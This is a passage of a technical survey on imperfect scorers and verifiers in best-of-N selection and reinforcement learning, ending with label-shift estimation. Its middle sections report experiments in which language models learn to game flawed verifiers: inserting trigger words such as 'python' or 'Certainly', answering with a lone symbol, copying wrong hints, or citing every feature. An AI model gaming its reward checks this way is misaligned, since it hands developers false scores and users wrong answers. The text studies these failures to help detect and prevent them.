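The scorer's errors average zero over all answers, but the error on the best of 10 averages 1.09, because an answer is more likely to win if the scorer has overrated it. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Selection still helps, since the winner's average quality rises with the number of answers compared, but it is a mistake to treat the winning score as a measure of that quality. If a user needs a quality above 2 and the best of 100 answers scores 3.55, there is a 63% chance that the answer's quality is too low. An unbiased scorer can therefore still produce mostly false positives among the answers it selects.

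A noisier scorer widens the gap between the selected candidate's score and its quality. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a higher expected score, 5.61, but a lower expected quality, 1.12.

### When extreme errors are common

When the errors in a score are normally distributed, extreme errors are so rare that a very high score usually requires good quality as well. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme errors are much more common, and the most likely cause of a very high score is one huge error on an ordinary answer.

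In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about a system that accepts any answer scoring above a cut-off. If the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of accepted answers falls back to the average for all answers as the cut-off rises. If the error's tail is instead light enough, as with normal errors, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers rises without limit.

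A small change to the example has a similar effect. Suppose a fault adds 10 points to the score of one answer in 1,000, chosen at random. The best of 10 answers has an expected quality of 1.08 and the best of 100 has 1.61, but the best of 1,000 has only about 0.97, because by then the winner is a faulty case 63% of the time. (A fault of fixed size is not strictly heavy-tailed, and quality would slowly rise again with many more draws.)

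A common safeguard in training is a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. Kwa and colleagues show that this safeguard can fail when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average score by any fixed amount if it very occasionally gives an answer whose score is far too high. The larger the error, the less often the model needs to give such an answer, and with a heavy tail the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the error grows.

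When Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, which predict human ratings of answers, most of the results looked light-tailed. But the theorem that quality keeps improving when errors are light-tailed also requires the errors to be independent of quality. In one of their examples, the scorer is exact except when quality is between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, yet the highest scores go to mediocre answers. The paper says the quality of the top-scoring answer approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. A direct calculation gives 1, since selection still favours the best of the mediocre answers, but either way quality stops improving. If the large errors affected only answers between −1 and 0, the limit would be 0, no better than a random pick.

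Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general rule for answers that are either right or wrong. As the number of draws grows, the chance that the top-scoring answer is right approaches the precision among the highest scores. A scorer with a good AUROC can still have low precision at the top, because AUROC averages over the whole range of scores.

### Drawing answers until one passes

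Some systems use a verifier that only accepts or rejects, and draw new answers until one passes. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right. Each try then yields an accepted right answer with probability *p* × TPR and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − *p*) × FPR. A rejection just leads to another try under the same conditions, so the answer that finally passes is right with probability

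*p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

This is the formula for precision, with *p* as the base rate. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, stress that no amount of compute can raise this limit. The table shows results for a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 when the system stops after a set number of tries.

| Chance that an answer is right | Tries allowed | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
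|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 18% | 4% | 78% |
| 20% | 10 | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| 20% | 100 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 1% | 10 | 7% | 38% | 55% |
| 1% | 100 | 15% | 84% | 0.2% |

On the harder task, more tries mostly produce a wrong answer where there would otherwise be no answer. Reaching 90% accuracy there would take a false positive rate (FPR) of about 0.1%. Misses matter less, because if the FPR were zero, every returned answer would be correct at any true positive rate (TPR) above zero, and a low TPR would only mean more tries.

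Real task sets mix easy and hard problems, and the mix among those still without an accepted answer changes with repeated tries. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with unit tests. Llama solves easy problems 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and 42% of the problems are hard. The verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table tracks the problems that still have no accepted answer.

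| Attempt | Share of remaining problems that are hard | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

Easy problems soon get an accepted answer, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard ones. The threshold for abstaining also determines when to stop. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, another attempt is worthwhile only if an answer accepted on that attempt would be right more than half the time. The third attempt fails that test, even ignoring the compute it uses. If the penalty is twice the reward, the system should stop after one attempt.

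Stroebl and colleagues also ran accepted programs through much more extensive tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed these tests more often, and some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. The paper calls the share of accepted answers that are wrong the "false positive rate", but this is one minus precision. It can fall while the standard false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that are accepted, rises. Iyengar found that unit tests on three coding benchmarks had a higher FPR for more capable models, perhaps because their remaining mistakes are subtler.

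Adding judges does not always help, because their errors can overlap. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. If judges erred independently, a majority vote among many of them would remove almost all false positives whenever each judge's FPR was below one half. Suppose instead that a third of wrong answers each fool 70% of judges, the rest each fool 5%, and every right answer convinces 90%. A single judge then has an FPR of 27%, while a majority vote among many judges has an FPR of 33%. If half the answers are right, voting lowers precision slightly, from 77% to 75%. In general, voting lowers the precision limit if it raises the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR.

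If developers can adjust the verifier's threshold, the accuracy they can reach depends on how many correct answers the verifier still accepts as its false positive rate approaches zero. Gupta and Joshi note that measurements with few samples cannot predict this part of the ROC curve. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses sampling methods and shows that the exact loss also depends on the generator's coverage of good answers.

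### Training against random errors

Training differs from repeated sampling because it changes *p*. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO, a widely used training method. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

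Suppose the verifier makes random errors, so right answers earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR. The average reward is *q* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, and the standard deviation is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Subtracting *q* from each average reward gives the average advantages:

right answers: (1 − *p*)(TPR − FPR) / σ

wrong answers: −*p*(TPR − FPR) / σ

The other quantities are positive when *p* is between 0 and 1, so the sign of TPR − FPR decides which kind of answer becomes more common. With a small learning rate η, and with all right answers treated as one class and all wrong answers as another, Rad and colleagues obtain

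rate of change of *p* = η × (TPR − FPR)/σ × [*p*(1 − *p*)]².

If the TPR exceeds the FPR, *p* rises towards 1. If the FPR is higher, *p* falls towards 0, and if the two are equal, *p* does not change on average. As long as TPR − FPR is positive, more verifier errors slow training but do not change the value *p* approaches, as Rad and colleagues point out.

The equation applies to each question separately, so training can make the model worse on some questions even when the average is good. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. On a problem where the verifier accepts only 51% of correct answers, training would make the model worse if the verifier also accepted more than 51% of wrong ones. Training also can't start if the model never produces a right answer, and a KL penalty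 keeps *p* below 1.

False positives and misses affect training speed differently even when TPR − FPR is the same. Suppose one verifier rejects 70% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, while another accepts all right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If *p* is 0.13, the equation predicts that initial progress is more than twice as fast with the first verifier, because its rewards vary less. Late in training, it predicts faster progress with the second. Rad and colleagues cite the late-stage result to explain why misses did less harm than false positives in their training runs, but that result implies misses should do more harm. The early-stage calculation fits their runs better.

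### What changes when errors recur

The derivation assumes random errors, but the errors of real verifiers are often systematic. For example, Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more.

A simplified form of training shows why it matters whether a verifier's errors are random or systematic. In each round, the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers in proportion to how often the verifier accepted them. At the start, 1% of the model's answers are right, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. If the errors are random, the verifier draws a fresh verdict each time it sees an answer. If they are systematic, it always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers, perhaps those containing a certain phrase, and always rejects the same 10% of right ones.

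| | Right answers, random errors | Right answers, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| After round 1 | 15% | 15% |
| After round 2 | 77% | 15% |
| After round 3 | 98% | 15% |

In both cases, the result of the first round equals the limit for repeated sampling. With random errors, each further round again multiplies the odds of a right answer by TPR/FPR, or 18. With systematic errors, the verifier always accepts the wrong answers that survive the first round. The FPR and TPR are now both 100%, so the rewards no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

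The outcome is worse if the verifier always accepts wrong answers containing the phrase but still rejects right answers at random one time in ten. TPR − FPR, which was 0.85 before training in every version of the example, then falls to −0.1 after the first round, and the share of right answers starts to decline.

Rad and colleagues note that both rates may change as a model trains, in which case their equation gives only the direction at that moment. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so a trigger phrase that the model never writes does no harm. Mathematical corrections for noisy rewards use error rates as inputs, but *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that analysing systematic errors requires knowing their pattern as well.

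### Why low error on old answers is not enough

In the random column of the table, only the share of right answers changes. This is label shift, and it raises the verifier's precision. In the systematic column, the wrong answers also change, because training moves them into the region that the verifier accepts. This has the same effect as a misleading cue becoming more common among negatives, except that here the optimiser causes the increase. Training also reduces misses, because the model stops producing the right answers that the verifier always rejects.

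A rising false positive rate (FPR) can partly cancel the gain in precision from a larger share of right answers. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier whose FPR rose from 32% to 83% as the models it checked became stronger. Suppose its true positive rate were 90% and the share of right answers rose from 20% to 50%. Precision would rise from 41% to 52%, compared with 74% if the FPR had stayed at 32%. The reported FPRs come from comparing different models, and nobody has directly measured how far such tests understate exploitable false positives during training.

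A verifier or scorer can be accurate on a model's answers before training and useless on its answers after training. Suppose a scorer is exact except on one type of worthless answer, which has a quality of 0 but gets the full score of 1. If this type makes up one in 10,000 of the model's answers, the scorer's mean squared error is only 0.0001. If training then makes the model produce only this type, the average score is 1 even though the average quality is 0.

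The possible loss depends on how far the distribution of answers has shifted. Let *C* be the average, over the new answers, of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. By a standard inequality, the average error on the new answers is at most √(*C* × old mean squared error). In the example, *C* is 10,000, so the bound is 1, and the actual error equals it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related result in the other direction. They measure *C* for the answers of a better model that the developer would like to match. For any method of using the scores, there are cases in which it falls short of that model by at least ¼√(*C* × old mean squared error).

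Rare answers hardly affect the measured error. Suppose ordinary answers have a quality of 0.5, and a rare type also scores 0.5 whether its answers are excellent or worthless. A method that favours the rare type produces false positives if the answers are worthless, and a method that avoids them misses good answers if they are excellent.

Selecting the best of *N* answers limits the shift, because it can make any answer at most *N* times as likely. If one in 10,000 answers is of the faulty type, the best of 100 will be faulty at most 1% of the time. Huang, Block and colleagues show that the selected answers can still get worse once *N* is large enough. Training has no such built-in limit, so over enough rounds a type of answer that made up one in 10,000 test cases can become the model's usual answer. Developers therefore need to measure the scorer's errors again on the model's current answers.

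## Experiments in which models train against an imperfect verifier

Measuring how a scorer's errors change during training requires a second, trusted score for the same answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model as a cheap substitute for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, so it peaked at *d* = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot cause such a fall, so the errors must have had heavier tails or depended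 on the answers. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a similar set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence only until the divergence reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence. They also cite later work that found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

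### Arithmetic with damaged verifiers

A verifier's errors are easiest to track on tasks where an exact check also exists. Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic questions with three to six numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and a program that served as an exact verifier. They introduced known types of error into copies of this verifier and trained a model against each copy. The exact verifier also scored the answers, but its scores were not used in training.

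Two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions and four answers to each. The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 further questions, with 16 attempts at each.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
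| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory predicts when the TPR exceeds the FPR. The delay could still leave a model with a much lower score after 500 steps. OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

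Models also differ in how well they tolerate random errors. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that reversed the verdicts on a fixed share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of questions reversed, and 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the TPR still exceeded the FPR by 40 points.

Systematic false negatives also delayed improvement, because the models first had to learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. Models can avoid false negatives this way only if the verifier accepts some form of answer. If a verifier rejected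 every answer on a whole subject, the model would learn nothing from training on that subject.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward of 1, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from, and training stalled while many answers were still wrong. With a tolerance of 100% instead of 10%, final accuracy was similar, at 66.9% for Qwen and 50.8% for OLMo.

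### Two trigger words

The words "Certainly" and "python" were equally valid ways to earn a reward, but they led to very different behaviour. A model trained with "Certainly" began its answers with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once every answer contained the word, correctness no longer affected the reward, so accuracy stopped improving.

A model trained with "python" wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output. In one example, the right answer was 79.637 and the invented output was about −33.05. Training reinforced this way of answering, and the model could no longer do arithmetic it had been able to do before.

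Egashira and colleagues use a measure called conditional advantage to predict which outcome a trigger will produce. For a trigger *t*, it is the average of *A\**(*y*) over all answers *y* that contain *t*, where *A\** is the advantage the exact verifier would have given. A positive value means answers with the trigger are better than average.

The researchers tested the idea with 51 three-word phrases, training OLMo once with each as the trigger. These four runs show the pattern.

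| Accepted phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more frequent one, "Reason step by", caused a collapse. It comes from the instructions in the prompt, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rare enough that right answers without it earned most of the reward, and the phrase did not spread.

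An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier's false positive rate stayed at zero and the model learned normally. It did worse than the base models when the verifier accepted nearly correct answers. At most tolerances its accuracy eventually fell, probably because it could already produce such answers and earned full reward for them.

The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a reward for a wrong answer only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word.

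### A smaller error region that did more harm

A lower initial FPR did not guarantee a better result. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the verifier accepted only those slightly too high or only those slightly too low. This verifier initially accepted fewer wrong answers than the symmetric one, but its FPR also rose to nearly 1, and the final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo.

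The researchers suggest that a one-sided range of accepted answers pushes the model towards overestimates or underestimates. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model's arithmetic is off by up to 5 in either direction. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, answers centred on 100 always earn the reward. If it accepts only 100 to 110, about half of those answers lose the reward, whereas answers centred on 105 always earn it, so training favours an upward bias that the model did not have before.

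### Explanations with too many reasons

Gandhudi and colleagues found a similar effect when a language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain the decisions of small programs. The programs allow or block an action by a software agent, depending on ten features such as the tool and the user's role, and the model had to cite the features responsible for each decision. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, a computer could work out exactly which features mattered.

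The true score, which has a maximum of 1, penalises both missing and irrelevant features. It was 0.731 before training and averaged 0.871 after training with the exact score. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to pass this test by citing nearly every feature. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 and the true score fell to 0.639.

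Other flaws had little effect. One verifier used an outdated copy of the program that lacked one rule, and its scores were far too low. It still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and the true score reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs. Ranking matters more than the level of the scores here because training compares answers within a group.

Random noise did more harm here than in the arithmetic experiment. When the verifier had a 15% chance of misreading whether an explanation cited each feature, the final true scores were 0.678 and 0.648, both below the starting point. The noise levels in the two experiments are not comparable, though, because with ten features, a 15% error rate on each means the verifier misreads at least one feature in about 80% of explanations.

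In the original set-up, results were about 0.22 points worse with the flawed verifier that ignored irrelevant features than with the exact score. In ten runs with a second implementation, the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096 points. Gandhudi and colleagues tested several explanations for why the two set-ups differed, but none worked.

### Ordinary and stronger code tests

In these experiments, researchers chose the verifier's flaws, so the results do not show how much damage the errors of existing verifiers cause. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines that damage using MBPP, a public set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per task. A program that passes the original tests but fails any of the extra ones counts as a false positive.

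Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct in two conditions on the same 250 tasks, using GRPO, five random seeds and 400 steps. One condition rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other rewarded them for passing the extra tests instead. Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

Training with the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than training with the stronger tests, but the resulting models were about equally good. On 292 new tasks, scored with extra tests, the models trained on the stronger tests did better by 0.20 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance.

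This result does not mean that weak tests are harmless, because training raised accuracy on the new tasks by only about two points on average in either condition. A gap of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

A check before training predicted which tasks would produce false positives. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of the passing programs failed the extra tests. Across 216 tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On tasks the check had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

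Some of these false positives were correct programs that the extra tests wrongly rejected. Zhang classified all 2,821 using written rules and human judgement. 47.57% were definitely wrong code, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest failed for other reasons, including faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as closer checking uncovered more faults in the tests. Comparing the two test suites had therefore greatly overstated the number of real errors.

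### Selection of existing errors or learned exploitation

False positives can earn reward during training in two ways. In selection of existing errors, the verifier fails to reject mistakes the model already makes. In learned exploitation, these mistakes become more common because they earn reward.

Zhang's results mostly point to selection. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. For 11 tasks with persistent false positives, Zhang sampled new programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In nine of the 11, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' false positives. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on one trick.

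In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only wrong code. In the other groups, wrong programs that passed earned the same reward as correct ones, so the reward did not favour wrong programs over correct ones.

Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, gave similar results. The prior check had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.70 with the later false positives, and 45% and 63% of the false positives were definitely wrong code. Zhang then trained both models for 800 steps, with three seeds, and found no growth in the share of groups whose passing programs were all false positives. The test could probably have detected a rise of about 3.4 percentage points over the run for the DeepSeek model, but it would have missed a rise of four points for the Llama model more often than not.

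An error can be present before training and still spread. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for this when the verifier accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let *q* be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let *g*, *h* and *n* be the gradients of the log-probabilities of right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers, which are the directions of change in the model that raise each probability fastest. With very small training steps, *q* grows when

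(*h* − *g*) · (*g* − *n*) + *q*‖*h* − *g*‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and it increases with *q*, so common errors tend to reinforce themselves. The first term is positive when learning to prefer right answers to rejected ones also makes the accepted errors more likely relative to the right answers. It can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the errors become rarer.

In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose when *q* started at 0.1, rose and then fell when *q* started at 0.3, and fell throughout when it started at 0.5. These values apply only to that simulation, but the pattern fits the arithmetic runs, where frequent triggers did more harm.

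The same paper tested a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right. The model had seen copying before reinforcement learning, just as Zhang's models had already made their programming errors, but here copying displaced the right answers.

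### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

Models can also learn to exploit existing verifiers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared verifiers that check mathematical answers against a key. When rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. These wrong rejections became more common with stronger models and more varied questions.

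A language model therefore reviewed every answer that the rules had rejected. The experiments used a small model both unmodified and fine-tuned for this task. On a fixed set of rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the model's average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its true positive rate from 0.49 to 0.62.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each verifier, using GPT-4o as the trusted reference. GPT-4o agreed closely with human judges on a sample of 1,000 answers, though it is not an exact verifier. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, taken at the best point in each run.

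| Verifier used in training | Benchmark score | Reward compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | Close throughout |
| Rules and the original model | 57.3 | Close throughout |
| Rules and the fine-tuned model | 55.6 | Separated after about step 450 |

With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward suddenly rose at about step 450, while the reference score fell steeply and training collapsed. Qwen had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long meaningless text. The fine-tuned verifier had scored better on the fixed test set, so the test results did not predict this failure.

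Huang and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Empty answers, such as a lone symbol, fooled the original verifier 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%. Meaningless text fooled the original 20.8% of the time and the fine-tuned one 10.6%. The original verifier was therefore also exploitable, though Qwen did not exploit it. The researchers suggest that Qwen was not strong enough to find these weaknesses. That does not fully explain the difference, because the same starting model did find such weaknesses in the fine-tuned verifier. Chance may also have played a part, as the paper shows only one training curve per verifier.

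Higher accuracy did not always make a verifier easier to exploit. xVerify-3B was more accurate than the fine-tuned model on the fixed set, with a precision of 0.90 and a TPR of 0.78. It gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and the main kinds of deceptive answer fooled it at most 1.1% of the time. When it supplied the training reward, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference. Another verifier, general-verifier, had the same precision and a higher TPR, but one kind of deceptive answer fooled it 28.5% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how a verifier handles the strange answers that training can produce.

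The rule-based verifier's false negatives seem to have limited how well the model learned, as well as slowing it down. Training with the rules alone produced a lower score than training with the rules and the original model combined, even with more computation. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, models avoided false negatives by changing the form of their answers. Some mathematical answers may have no form that the rules accept and the model can easily find.

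### Why the results differ

The errors researchers inject are often simple and reliable, which makes them easy to learn. But the table shows that the difference between injected and natural errors does not explain all of the results. The table also covers whether one trick earns rewards on many different questions.

| Experiment | Source of the errors | One trick works on many questions | Result |
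|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, false positives | Injected | Yes, for most triggers | Stalled or collapsed, unless the trigger stayed rare |
| Moya and colleagues, digit replacement | Injected | Yes | 2.2% right after 20 rounds |
| Gandhudi and colleagues, irrelevant features ignored | Injected | Yes | True score fell within 150 steps |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned verifier | Natural | Yes | Collapsed after about step 450 |
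| Zhang, original code tests | Natural | Mostly no | No detected growth in 800 steps |

A single word or symbol can earn a reward on every question, so each training step reinforces the same behaviour. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were mostly ordinary mistakes that passed the few tests for one task, so reinforcing one of them would not obviously help with the next. This explanation fits the five experiments, but none of them varied only whether the same error could earn a reward across tasks.

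With other natural verifiers, a shared trick can spread quickly. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" when a language-model judge accepted stock openings to an argument. In another experiment with a judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The other five didn't collapse despite having the same set-up, so chance partly determines whether a model finds a trick.

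Gupta and Joshi conclude that outcomes depend mainly on whether a model can exploit an error and less on how often the error occurs. The evidence supports this distinction, but the distinction predicts little if researchers call an error exploitable only after a model has exploited it. Trigger frequency and conditional advantage are more useful because developers can measure both before training if they already know the trigger.

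**Model size.** Larger models are not consistently safer or more vulnerable. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern of delays, stalls and collapses in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. A model's existing ability seems to matter more than its size. In the second implementation by Gandhudi and colleagues, one model started with a true score of 0.672 and lost only 0.017 to the flawed verifier. After more initial training, the same model started at 0.764 and lost 0.087. Zhang tested models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and makes no claim about larger ones, which might find exploits that these could not.

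A short experiment can miss exploitation that starts late. The arithmetic verifier's FPR approached 1 by about step 50, but Huang and colleagues' model did not begin to exploit its verifier until about step 450. Zhang's original runs stopped at step 400, so the 800-step runs are stronger evidence against late exploitation. Step counts are only a rough guide, though, because the studies used different models, tasks and numbers of answers per step.

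Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen, and that the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Some Qwen models improve on mathematics benchmarks even when the reward carries no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on one benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama models improved little or got worse. Small differences in benchmark scores, such as the 2.3 points between Huang and colleagues' first two verifiers, are therefore weaker evidence about verifier quality than a growing gap between the training reward and a trusted score.

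## Trials of corrections

An experimenter can compare a training reward with a trusted score, but someone running a deployed model usually has only its outputs and a stream of unlabelled cases. Some corrections use little more than that. Others change what the model learns from, for example by rewarding it for abstaining, stating penalties for errors or using stronger code tests.

### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled cases

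The label-shift formula corrects a model's scores for a new base rate, π, but someone has to supply that rate. One way to estimate it starts from the share of cases that raise an alert, which is

alert rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (alert rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a hospital's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and it raises alerts on 5.85% of new cases, the estimated base rate is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. With more than two classes, the same calculation inverts the confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for each true class. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes this as one of the oldest approaches to the problem. Zachary Lipton and colleagues used it in 2018 in black box shift learning, which reweights the training data to match the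 estimate and retrains the classifier.

The calculation needs only yes/no outputs, but estimating a low base rate takes many cases. The estimate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 new cases, and about 0.9 points with 1,000, which is nearly as large as the estimate. Uncertainty about the true and false positive rates increases the error further.

Saerens and colleagues use expectation-maximisation to estimate the base rate from the model's scores instead of its yes/no answers. The procedure starts from the training base rate and corrects every new score with the label-shift formula. It then takes the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate of the base rate, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

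Suppose the hospital's classifier learned from balanced data and returns only two scores, 0.947 with an alert and 0.095 without one, which are the right probabilities in a balanced population. If 5.85% of new cases raise an alert, the prevalence estimate falls from 50% to 14.5%, 6.1%, 3.8% and 2.8%, and eventually settles at 1%. This matches the confusion-matrix estimate, but graded scores give the procedure more information. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), the procedure did better than a confusion-matrix estimate in Saerens and colleagues' own experiments.

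That advantage depends on the scores being accurate probabilities. If the classifier in the example returned 0.99 and 0.01 for the same cases, its TPR and FPR would not change, but expectation-maximisation would converge to 4.9% instead of 1%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* notes that later work rarely mentions this assumption. Calibrating the scores first helps only partly, according to *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022).

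How well a correction works also depends on the calibration method. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides a network's raw class scores by a single number. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that on CIFAR-10 this left the average predictions systematically different from the true class proportions. Expectation-maximisation outperformed black box shift learning when used with a version of temperature scaling that corrects this bias.

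Both methods assume pure label shift. Suppose the hospital's new cases include no positives and the true FPR has risen to 6%. The alert rate is then 6%, and the confusion-matrix formula gives a plausible base rate of 0.01 / 0.85, or 1.2%, even though every alert is false. An alert rate below 5% would reveal a problem by giving a negative base rate, but a modest rise in the FPR looks exactly like a rise in the base rate.

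Labelling 20 randomly chosen alerts would test whether the base rate is really 1.2%. If it were, about 18% of alerts would be correct, and the chance of finding no correct alert in the sample would be only about 2%.

Even a correct estimate of the base rate can increase misses. At a base rate of 1%, the corrected score for an alert in the example is 0.154. If the hospital keeps a threshold of 0.5, it will receive no alerts. Per 10,000 cases, that removes 495 false positives but also 90 true positives. Accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, but the classifier is useless for screening, so the hospital also needs a lower threshold.

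Two extensions relax the assumption that cases within each class stay the same. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and assumes that only their shares change. This approach could cover a hospital that starts to see more of a hard-to-detect form of a disease, but not a kind of negative case that was absent from the training data.

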